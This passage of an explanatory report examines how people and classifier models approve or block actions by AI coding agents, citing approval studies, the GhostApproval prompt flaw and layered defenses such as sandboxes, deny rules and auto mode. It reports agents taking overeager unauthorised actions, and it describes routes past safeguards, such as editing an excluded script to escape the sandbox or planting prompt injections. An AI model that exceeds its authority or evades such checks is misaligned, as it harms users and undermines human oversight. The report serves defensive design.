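Experiments from 2026 suggest that many users would not. In the largest, people approved a clearly dangerous command about six times in seven.

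### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered approval prompts. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

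Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier did equally well at any point in a session.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these.

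| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier caught alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They caught six, so the commands it missed were probably harder for people too.

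People might catch more dangerous actions if the software asked them to review only the doubtful ones. The testers saw the dangerous command among routine ones, with no sign that it deserved attention. The danger would be easier to notice if prompts were rare and explained why an action was doubtful, but the study didn't test prompts like that.

### What the experiment leaves open

With so many testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points, but the study's design is a larger source of uncertainty.

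Anthropic's testers had nothing of their own to lose. Some may have reasoned that a command couldn't do much harm in a test environment, and might have been more careful on their own computers. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 82.2% of those asked said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. However, knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made the testers more careful than usual.

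The commands were also obviously dangerous. People would presumably miss a call with an attacker's address in the recipient field more often, because it looks much like a legitimate one. The classifier might miss it more often too, since Rehberger's attack got past auto mode with ordinary-looking code.

Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused in this experiment. Someone who refused every command would have caught all the dangerous ones but made the agent useless, so a fair comparison has to count both the dangerous commands caught and the harmless ones refused.

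Fatigue may not fully explain the decline during long sessions. Testers who had answered more than 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Randomizing the position of the dangerous prompt would help separate the two explanations, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so.

Anthropic used this study, too, to promote auto mode. Willison, who has often criticised the security of coding agents, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

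### Independent studies of approval

People did better in an experiment with fewer decisions and more bad requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 proposed actions each. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows.

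Four groups of 20 people saw different prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant events linked to the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

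People approved fewer unsafe actions when they had more information, but they took longer and refused a few more legitimate actions. The benefit of the last addition, linking the events, is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimated that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

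Even the group with the barest prompt refused 45% of the unsafe actions, more than three times the share in Anthropic's experiment. These volunteers made only 12 decisions each, and on average half of the requests were bad. In ordinary work, bad requests are rare and people are busy with something else. The 24.2% approval rate for unsafe actions, almost a quarter, is therefore probably close to a best case.

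People also tend to trust what an agent tells them. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a note hidden in a CV biased the agent's advice about whom to hire. Only 8.6% of participants noticed a problem and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% had been confident they could recognise AI risks. Technical experts did worse than others in some tasks. The experiment tested more than approval prompts, but a user who believes the agent's account has little reason to refuse an action that follows from it.

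Surveys suggest that many developers know they aren't reading closely. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners how they handled approval prompts, and let them choose more than one answer:

- 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully.
- 33.6% said they skimmed them.
- 20.6% said they approved by default.

A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think the true share is higher because people were judging themselves. One interviewee said that approval prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Most practitioners said they check some requests more closely, and 76.6% named requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

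Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. A command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code may not reveal it.

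Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful when approving actions either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Teaching people about the dangers may therefore achieve little by itself.

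Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and reading sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives the developer something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that careful people are more likely to read diffs.

### Why people approve 97% of prompts but reject 39% of plans

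Users of Claude Code approve 97% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who approve many prompts gradually stop paying attention to what they are approving. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity name it as a core weakness of human oversight. The same document cites work in which Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause this fatigue deliberately, or to exploit people's trust in harmless-looking summaries.

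A high approval rate is not by itself evidence of fatigue. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless and wanted, a perfectly attentive user will approve those 97. The evidence for inattention comes from experiments where the researchers knew which requests were dangerous.

Users are much more critical of plans. When Claude explains how it intends to do a task and asks for approval, they reject the plan 39% of the time. This could mean people think harder about a few large questions than many small ones, and that developers should replace some approval prompts with plans.

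But plans may be wrong more often than individual commands. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupted their agents. The most common reason, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. A wrong or overcomplicated approach was named by 54%, and a risky or destructive command by only 34%. The first two problems are easy to see in a plan. People may also reject a plan to get it revised, which takes a moment and can save hours of useless work.

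A user who rejects an overcomplicated plan might not notice a dangerous step in a simple one. To find out, researchers would have to repeat Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous step inside a plan.

A plan also can't show values that the agent hasn't found yet. A step such as "email the summary to my manager" seems harmless before the agent looks up the address. Approving the plan could reasonably replace a separate prompt for each page the agent reads, but the recipient would still need checking after the agent fills it in.

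### Asking less often

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models human attention as limited. Reviewers in the model tire a little with each request, so an agent that asks a person to approve every action can be less safe than one that asks about only some. The paper calculates this from assumptions about fatigue and doesn't measure how real people behave.

An experiment with real people was less encouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. For the second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred to participants the other ten, including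 all seven that went too far. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

| Group | Average prompts per person | Out-of-scope actions approved when asked | All out-of-scope actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model handled some actions | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Wrote standing rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

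Participants with fewer prompts did not answer them more carefully. Those who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were still asked to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions. Participants in this group explicitly approved 133 of the 148 out-of-scope actions that ran. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

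The third group's approval rate is high partly because people who had chosen "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, and they would probably have refused. But the last column counts everyone, and this group still blocked the least. Yan also recruited some extra participants for this group alone, so the comparison is less reliable than it would be with full random assignment.

The actions were milder than a destructive command. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome even though they hadn't asked for it. Eighteen prompts in a day are also too few to show much about the fatigue that sets in after 50. Still, the result suggests that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough on its own, because people also approve actions when they are fresh, well informed and think the agent is being helpful.

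Employers could check whether their reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors in an agent's output and recording which ones the reviewers miss, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes. Anthropic's experiment used a similar method. The paper also suggests rotating people between tasks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the output they approve. A developer approving an agent's commands in the middle of a project usually does benefit, because each refusal delays their own work.

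### Prompts that misinform

Paying attention doesn't help users if the approval prompt leaves out the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. The agent ran with automatic approval in 80 of these and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some reports involving both problems. The prompts typically showed a command without its effect on the user's files. Even a short, familiar command can start a script whose contents the user has never seen.

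An approval prompt can also misdescribe the action. In July 2026, *GhostApproval*, from the security company Wiz, described a flaw in AI coding assistants in which the approval dialog named one file but the assistant wrote to another. Wiz found variations of the flaw in six products. Amazon, Google and Cursor released fixes between 22 May and 5 June. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the reports but had announced no fix by publication, and Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* advised their users to watch for updates.

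The sixth product was Claude Code. Anthropic replied to Wiz that the problem was outside its threat model, the set of attacks the product is supposed to withstand. Users must confirm that they trust a folder before starting Claude Code in it, and in this case the user had also approved the edit. On this view, the user was responsible for the result.

Wiz answers that consent requires accurate information. Someone who agrees to change one file hasn't agreed to change another. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for the first confirmation, because people do take a risk when they open a stranger's project. It is weaker for the second, because people can't meaningfully approve an edit if the prompt shows the wrong file. In Wiz's test, Claude had identified the real file in its reasoning, so the information was available but missing from the prompt.

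On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that a warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz reported the flaw. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected. Both accounts could be true if the first warning didn't cover the case Wiz tested. Wiz confirms that versions from 2.1.173 onwards identify the real file and warn the user before writing to it if it is sensitive.

송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘*, reported in November that a security researcher had found a similar problem in Claude Code's extension for the code editor VS Code. According to the researcher, Anthropic had corrected the command-line version, but the extension's approval window still hid the symbolic link's real target. Anthropic closed the researcher's report as informational, as it had Wiz's.

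Browser agents can give the user even less information. When Choi and colleagues made agents click "buy" instead of a button to show more of a review, Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation first. But the message stated only that the agent intended to click an element, without identifying the element or giving a reason, so a user could not tell the purchase from a harmless click.

The coding agents in the same study did give reasons beside the approval prompt, but those reasons repeated the planted information. In the pull request demonstration, a developer could have found the harmful code by checking the request outside the agent, but Choi and colleagues observe that this defeats the purpose of having an agent do the review.

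### What a prompt needs to show

These failures suggest several rules for the design of approval prompts.

Developers should show the target that the action will actually reach, such as a file's real location or a recipient's full email address instead of "my manager". GhostApproval is the clearest evidence for this rule. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, nearly a third of the practitioners said that they check which file a prompt names, and a wrong name would mislead them. Wiz also recommends an explicit warning when the target is outside the project. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the exact arguments approved fewer unsafe actions than people who saw only a short description, but each group had 20 people, so some of the difference may be chance.

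The approval prompt has to appear before the action. Wiz found that Windsurf saved changes before its "accept" and "reject" buttons appeared, and that Amazon's assistant offered to undo a change only after making it. An undo button is enough for edits to a draft, but it can't protect against a change that immediately lets an attacker into the computer, and it can't recall an email that has been sent.

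Users also need to see where an important value came from. The software should get the source from its own records, because an agent that has accepted false information will repeat it in its explanation. The most informative prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment quoted the user's original restriction, described the combined effect of the agent's steps, and linked that description to the recorded events. For the emailed summary, a prompt could show the words "my manager" next to the address and state that the agent found the address on a web page. The user might then spot an error in seconds that the address alone would not reveal.

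Such records can also have gaps. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software missed 13 of 120 violations, and a confident summary could mislead the user about those. They recommend telling users when evidence is missing. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, their linked prompt worked no better than the plain log, and people approved 7 of 30 such actions with either version.

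Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because a warning made the agent look transparent. The warnings that worked interrupted the user and were easy to verify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also hand an action back to a person, who then changes its arguments. If a good email has the wrong address, for example, the person can correct the address instead of having to approve or reject the email as it is.

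Finally, the software should ask again if anything relevant changes after approval. Hossain and colleagues include this among their design principles, and it matters because Kodathala and colleagues found systems that could swap an approved call for another. A hash reveals changed arguments, but the software has to check separately for changed circumstances, such as a new manager.

Each repeated question adds another prompt, and after their first 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers refused only about one in twenty dangerous commands. Software can reduce the number of prompts by rechecking silently and asking again only when a change could affect the person's decision. For example, it would ask again about a new recipient but not about a corrected spelling mistake in the summary.

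## Which actions should be blocked, checked, confirmed or allowed?

People who have to approve every tool call soon stop reading the requests. A safer design handles most calls without asking and requires a person's approval only for the few that need it.

Suppose planted text persuades a coding agent to send the user's cloud access key to an attacker's website. Seven layers could prevent or limit the damage, each acting when the one before it has failed:

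1. *Tools and credentials.* An agent that never received the key has nothing to send.
2. *Sandbox.* If the key is on the machine anyway, a sandbox can stop the agent's commands from reading it or from connecting to the attacker's site.
3. *Fixed denials.* If the sandbox permits both, a rule can refuse any call that touches the key file.
4. *Allow rules.* If no denial matches, the call skips review only if the user has already allowed calls of that kind. A short list of precise rules leaves this one for the next layer.
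5. *A second model.* A reviewing model may recognise that a key is about to leave for an unknown site.
6. *A person.* If the model refers the call to the user, the user can refuse it.
7. *Undoing.* If the user approves it by mistake, they can cancel the key. That stops further use but doesn't reverse anything the attacker has already done.

Software or the operating system enforces the first three layers, so they can hold no matter how persuasive the planted text is. OpenAI advises companies that such controls must keep working when an agent is "mistaken or misaligned". Checks by a second model or a person rely on judgement, and an attacker can mislead either.

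### Tools and credentials the agent never receives

According to Anthropic, a Claude Code deny rule that names a whole tool removes that tool, while a narrower deny rule leaves the tool available and blocks only matching calls. Claude Code enforces these rules itself, whereas an instruction in the prompt, such as "never send email", influences only what the model tries to do.

Some agents need a password or key to prepare their work but not to carry it out. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex's cloud version therefore runs in two phases. The setup phase can use the network and the user's secrets to install software. The system removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

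Claude Code can also let a command use a credential without giving the command its real value, which Anthropic calls masking. The command receives a placeholder, and a proxy (a program that relays the command's network traffic) replaces it with the real value only in requests to sites the user has approved. If planted text causes the command to send the placeholder elsewhere, the attacker gets a useless string. The command can still misuse the real credential at an approved site, for example by deleting the user's projects there. Masking also requires some setup because Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect.

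### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a way to decide what an agent should go without. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three needs supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or through "another reliable means of validation". The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more, because C includes changes such as deleting a file as well as sending data out.

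Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's mailbox and sends replies. A spam message could tell it to forward private emails to an attacker. The developer can remove untrusted input by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, or remove its access to private data by running it in a test environment with no real data. To limit its ability to send messages, the developer can restrict it to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft.

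An agent can also change its combination partway through a session. For example, it might research a topic on the open web, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files. Text planted on the web could still distort its work on those files, but couldn't make it send their contents out.

Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as safe. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that an agent with A and C can do harm even without private data. Meta agreed and changed the diagram, explaining that the rule is a minimum bar for preventing the worst consequences of prompt injection and that meeting it doesn't make an agent secure.

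That reply corrects the claim but gives developers little help with agents that combine A and C. Much depends on how they interpret "sensitive systems". Suppose an agent can read a stranger's web page and delete a folder of irreplaceable photographs. If the folder counts as a sensitive system, the agent also has B and the rule requires supervision, but if only company databases count, the rule lets the agent do both unsupervised.

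The rule also doesn't cover stale arguments or the model's own mistakes, since both can occur without untrusted input. When an agent has all three properties, supervision usually means an approval prompt, but Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly, as most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

### Sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

A sandbox limits what a running command can reach. The operating system enforces the limits on the command and on any program it launches, so a harmless-looking script can't escape them by starting another program.

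| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| On by default? | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The active workspace, including temporary folders |
| Network access | No sites until someone approves them | Off |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | Has its own sandbox |

Both products also protect certain files inside the folders where commands can write. Codex makes its configuration folder and the folder that holds the project's version history read-only. Claude Code's sandbox protects its settings and the files a shell runs at startup. Without this protection, a command could change a setting and gain wider access later.

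Claude Code's sandbox has several gaps. It covers only shell commands, so Claude's file tools, web tools and connectors run outside it. By default, sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain credentials. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has chosen a stricter setting.

A list of approved sites doesn't prevent every leak either. Anthropic warns against approving a site as broad as GitHub, because anyone can open an account there, and a command could upload private data to an attacker's account. The proxy normally checks only the site's name and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic also says that any setup with network access can leak whatever the agent can read.

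Codex searches a stored index of the web instead of fetching live pages, so changes an attacker makes to a page while the agent is working don't reach the agent. Text planted before OpenAI indexed the page may still reach it.

The main drawback of a sandbox is that it breaks ordinary work. In Claude Code's sandbox, Docker doesn't work, and most database programs can't connect even to an approved site. The user can exclude a program from the sandbox, but it then runs with the user's full access. If the excluded program runs a script from the project folder, Claude can edit that script first to run its own code outside the sandbox.

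Claude may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In manual mode the user sees a prompt before the retry, and in auto mode the classifier allows or blocks it. A strict setting turns these retries off.

Adam and colleagues expect users to quickly switch off blanket restrictions that get in the way. They propose small sandboxes inside each tool, each wrapped around a single effect such as a file write. The sandbox would check the actual path against a policy for that call, and an automatic analysis of the tool's code would confirm that the developer hadn't left any effect unprotected. So far they have only a prototype, which assumes that someone has already written a correct policy and that tool developers will add the sandboxes.

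A sandbox does not block an outdated or injected argument that stays within its limits. For example, if an agent tries to overwrite a colleague's edit with an old copy of the same file, the sandbox allows the write because the file is in a permitted folder.

### Fixed denials

A fixed denial blocks an action even if the user, the agent or a reviewing model has approved it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies deny rules in every mode, including when the user has switched off approval prompts.

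Claude Code also has built-in protection against commands that delete the user's home folder, the working folder or the root of the file system. No allow rule can approve such a deletion. In auto mode, Claude Code prompts the user and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes.

These rules match the text of a command, but the same action can often be written another way. Anthropic notes that a rule for commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code, misses a push with an extra option before the word "push". The check on deletions can also miss some commands, and it doesn't cover other programs that delete files. A sandbox avoids this weakness because the operating system blocks the write itself, however the command is worded.

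### How allow rules erode

An allow rule lets a class of actions run without the user's confirmation. A user who has approved the same test command 30 times has good reason to write one, but the rule becomes risky if it also covers other actions.

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter can run any program it receives, including one that deletes files or contacts websites, so the two kinds of rule are almost equivalent in practice. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who had written a rule had allowed almost anything.

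A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff, a sizable minority of whom had allowed all commands beginning with "python" (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). One configuration file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals.

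An allow rule can also weaken the sandbox. In Claude Code, a rule that matches a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox. A user who only wanted fewer prompts may therefore have removed the limits on file and network access.

Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, including those for interpreters, and restores them when the user leaves it. Narrow rules stay in force, but Anthropic warns that even these can let through a destructive argument their author didn't foresee, such as a different script path. The `classifyAllShell` setting suspends all the user's shell allow rules in auto mode, which adds a short wait while the classifier reviews each command.

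### What auto mode's classifier sees

Auto mode is now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. The software first applies the user's rules. It then allows most read-only actions and file edits in the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages, Claude's tool calls (except read-only lookups such as file searches), and the project's CLAUDE.md instructions. Anthropic left out tool results because they may contain planted text, and Claude's explanations because they might mislead the classifier. When its engineers included both, the classifier did worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When they gave it only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

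With this design, the classifier can't see where a value came from. If a user asks Claude to email a summary to "my manager", the classifier sees the request and the address in the call, but not the directory entry or web page that supplied the address. It therefore treats many values that the user didn't name as suspect. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and Claude picks the job with the most similar name. Auto mode should block this because the job may belong to someone else.

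The software supplies some facts that the classifier would otherwise lack:

- *Destination.* Before Claude uploads code, the software checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. It trusts only the destinations that were set up when the session began, so Claude can't make a new one trusted by adding it.
- *Current state.* Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, the software looks for such changes and reports them to the classifier. This works like the checks against stale arguments, since the classifier judges the folder as it is now.
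- *Exact target.* If a command deletes a folder whose path is hidden in a variable, the classifier blocks it until Claude writes out the real path or the user names it.

Users can override some of the classifier's rules. A soft denial, such as the one on overwriting shared version history, no longer applies if the user asks for that exact action, though "Clean up the repo" isn't specific enough. A hard denial, such as the one on sending secrets or private code to an outside party, applies even if the user explicitly asks for the action. To do it anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

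But even a hard denial depends on a model's judgement, because the rules are written in ordinary language and the classifier has to recognise when an action breaks one. A company that needs a firmer limit can use a deny rule or a sandbox.

The classifier enforces restrictions that users state in conversation, such as "don't push until I've reviewed this". But it finds them by rereading the conversation at each check, so it can lose a restriction when the conversation is compacted, as the agent in the inbox accident did. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

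### How often the classifier is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic published a classifier's error rates on three sets of actions. The classifier first applies a fast yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking, then uses a slower reasoning stage to check the actions the filter flags.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
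|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, Claude tries to help but does something the user hasn't authorised. The classifier's slower stage cut false alarms by about 95%, but it let through roughly three times as many dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because a classifier that blocks one harmless call in twelve would constantly interrupt users, who might then switch it off.

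The 17% is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as consent to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when these misses were measured and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, so current rates may differ.

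Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, later tested the classifier for two weeks by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. When Apollo tested again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen, the miss rate had fallen from 12% to 7%.

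That 7% covers both the shared attacks and the unseen ones, so it somewhat understates the miss rate on unseen attacks. The improved classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If the earlier version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the improved one would miss about 8%. That reduction is still good evidence that the changes did more than patch particular attacks. Anthropic cautions that the 7% applies only to these deliberately difficult cases and isn't an error rate for ordinary work.

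When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and can try something else. The new attempt may be safer, but it may also be another harmful action that the classifier misses. If each of three harmful attempts had an independent 7% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 20% of the time. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions by hand. If no user is available, the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working. In March, Anthropic's design ended the run instead, which gave a misbehaving agent fewer chances.

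### What the flagged sessions can show

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, which seems to favour auto mode strongly. However, the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The grading model may also have misread some requests when judging how explicitly the user had asked for each action.

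Anthropic doesn't report how often its safety system flagged each kind of session. If it flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, serious harm would be equally common in both modes. That could happen if a blocked attempt made a session more likely to be flagged. The system may also have flagged auto mode sessions less often, in which case the comparison would understate auto mode's advantage.

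The result fits Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, but without random assignment it can't show by itself that switching to auto mode reduces harm.

### How Codex's Auto-review differs

Codex's Auto-review also replaces the person with a model, but it reviews far fewer actions. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the model reviews an action only when it would otherwise need the user's approval, such as leaving the sandbox or using a connector that can change data. Anything the sandbox permits runs without review.

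Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280. With manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
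|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most shell commands and network requests, with or without a sandbox | Requests that would otherwise need the user's approval |
| Does it see tool results? | No | Yes, the relevant ones |
| Does it see the agent's messages? | No | Yes, but not its hidden reasoning |
| When it stops | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

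Auto-review receives tool results, so it may be able to detect that a recipient's address came from a web page, but those results can also contain text planted to influence the reviewer. Anthropic withholds tool results from its classifier, which shields it from planted text but also hides where the address came from. Nobody has published a test that isolates which choice works better.

A Codex command can delete files in the workspace without review because Codex's sandbox permits it, whereas auto mode's classifier is supposed to block the irreversible deletion of files that existed before the session. But a command that auto mode wrongly approves runs with all of the user's access unless the user has switched on Claude Code's sandbox. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the feature in isolated environments. Auto mode has since become the default, while the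 sandbox is still off by default.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run outside code or steal data. The second figure drops to 90.2% when the test includes attacks that delete or tamper with data, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the missed cases not very serious. These rates don't show that Auto-review is better than Anthropic's auto mode, because the test cases were different, and Anthropic's overeager actions came from real sessions. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer.

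Both companies therefore treat their reviewing model as an addition to other limits. After Rehberger's attack on auto mode, Willison agreed with him that agents at risk from a determined attacker need to run in a sandbox, with restricted network access and no access to the user's keys or home folder.

### Drafts, delays and backups

A person can still be the right reviewer for a few important actions. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule requires a person's approval for a chosen kind of command, even in auto mode, so a team could have someone confirm every release and leave routine work to the classifier. Like a deny rule, an ask rule matches text, so it can miss the same command written another way.

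If every earlier check fails, the user may still be able to reverse the action. For files, this usually means using version control, which records successive versions of a project. Auto mode skips review of most edits in the project folder partly because the user can inspect them later through version control. Work that hasn't been saved as a version can still be lost, and OpenAI recommends saving versions frequently. Codex suggests read-only access for folders without version control.

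Backups protect against larger losses, but only if the agent can't delete them with the same credentials it uses for the original data. They also have to be recent and complete, unlike those in the July accident with a live database.

Users need a chance to stop an email before it is sent. The agent can write a draft for the user to send, so the user sees the actual recipient and the finished text first. Or the mail software can hold each message for, say, ten minutes so the user can cancel it. The address could go out of date during that delay, so the software should look up the manager's address again just before sending the message.

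Nothing at this layer restores secrecy, so private data needs protection at the earliest ones.

### Eight actions, sorted

The table gives one reasonable layer for each action by an assistant that can use the user's mail, browser and shell. Three questions help to choose the layer: whether the user can undo the action, whether it reaches anyone outside the user's own environment, and where its authority-bearing argument came from.

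| Action | Can the user undo it? | Outside reach | Source of the argument | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a summary in the project folder | Yes, with version control | None | The user named the folder | Allow, inside the sandbox |
| Open a link from a stranger's email | No | The site's owner sees the request | The stranger | Check: open it unchanged, in a browser with no logins |
| Install a package named on a web page | Partly | Outside code runs on the computer | The page's author | Check: second model, then sandbox |
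| Delete last year's log files | Only from a backup | None | The agent's own search | Check: second model, and move the files to a recoverable folder |
| Email a summary to "my manager" | No | One recipient | The company directory | Confirm the address, then delay sending |
| Pay an invoice in the browser | Sometimes | Money leaves the account | The invoice | Confirm the payee and amount |
| Loosen its own permission settings | Yes, but perhaps too late | Could expose everything | Any source | Block with a fixed denial |
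| Send an access key to an unfamiliar website | No | An outsider gets the key | Any source | Block: withhold the key and deny the transfer |

The source of an argument can change the decision for the same action. If the user types the manager's full address, the software can check that the call uses the same address and send the email after a short delay, without asking for confirmation. If the address came from a web page and doesn't match the directory, the software should block the call.

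Auto mode applies a similar rule to the package. It normally allows Claude to install software that the project's files already list, but it blocks downloading and running code from elsewhere. A listed package can still become unsafe if its ownership changes, so the installation should run in a sandbox that can't reach the user's credentials.

Deleting the log files carries some risk even though the user asked for it and nothing leaves the computer. The agent chose the exact files, and a search for "last year" may also match records that the user has to keep. Moving the files to a recoverable folder for 30 days uses only disk space and lets the user correct a mistake they didn't spot in advance.

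Payments need the most careful checking by the user, because the software can't recognise a well-forged invoice. The confirmation prompt should show whether the user has paid that account before. For a new payee, the user should confirm the account number using contact details that didn't come from the invoice, such as a phone number already on file.
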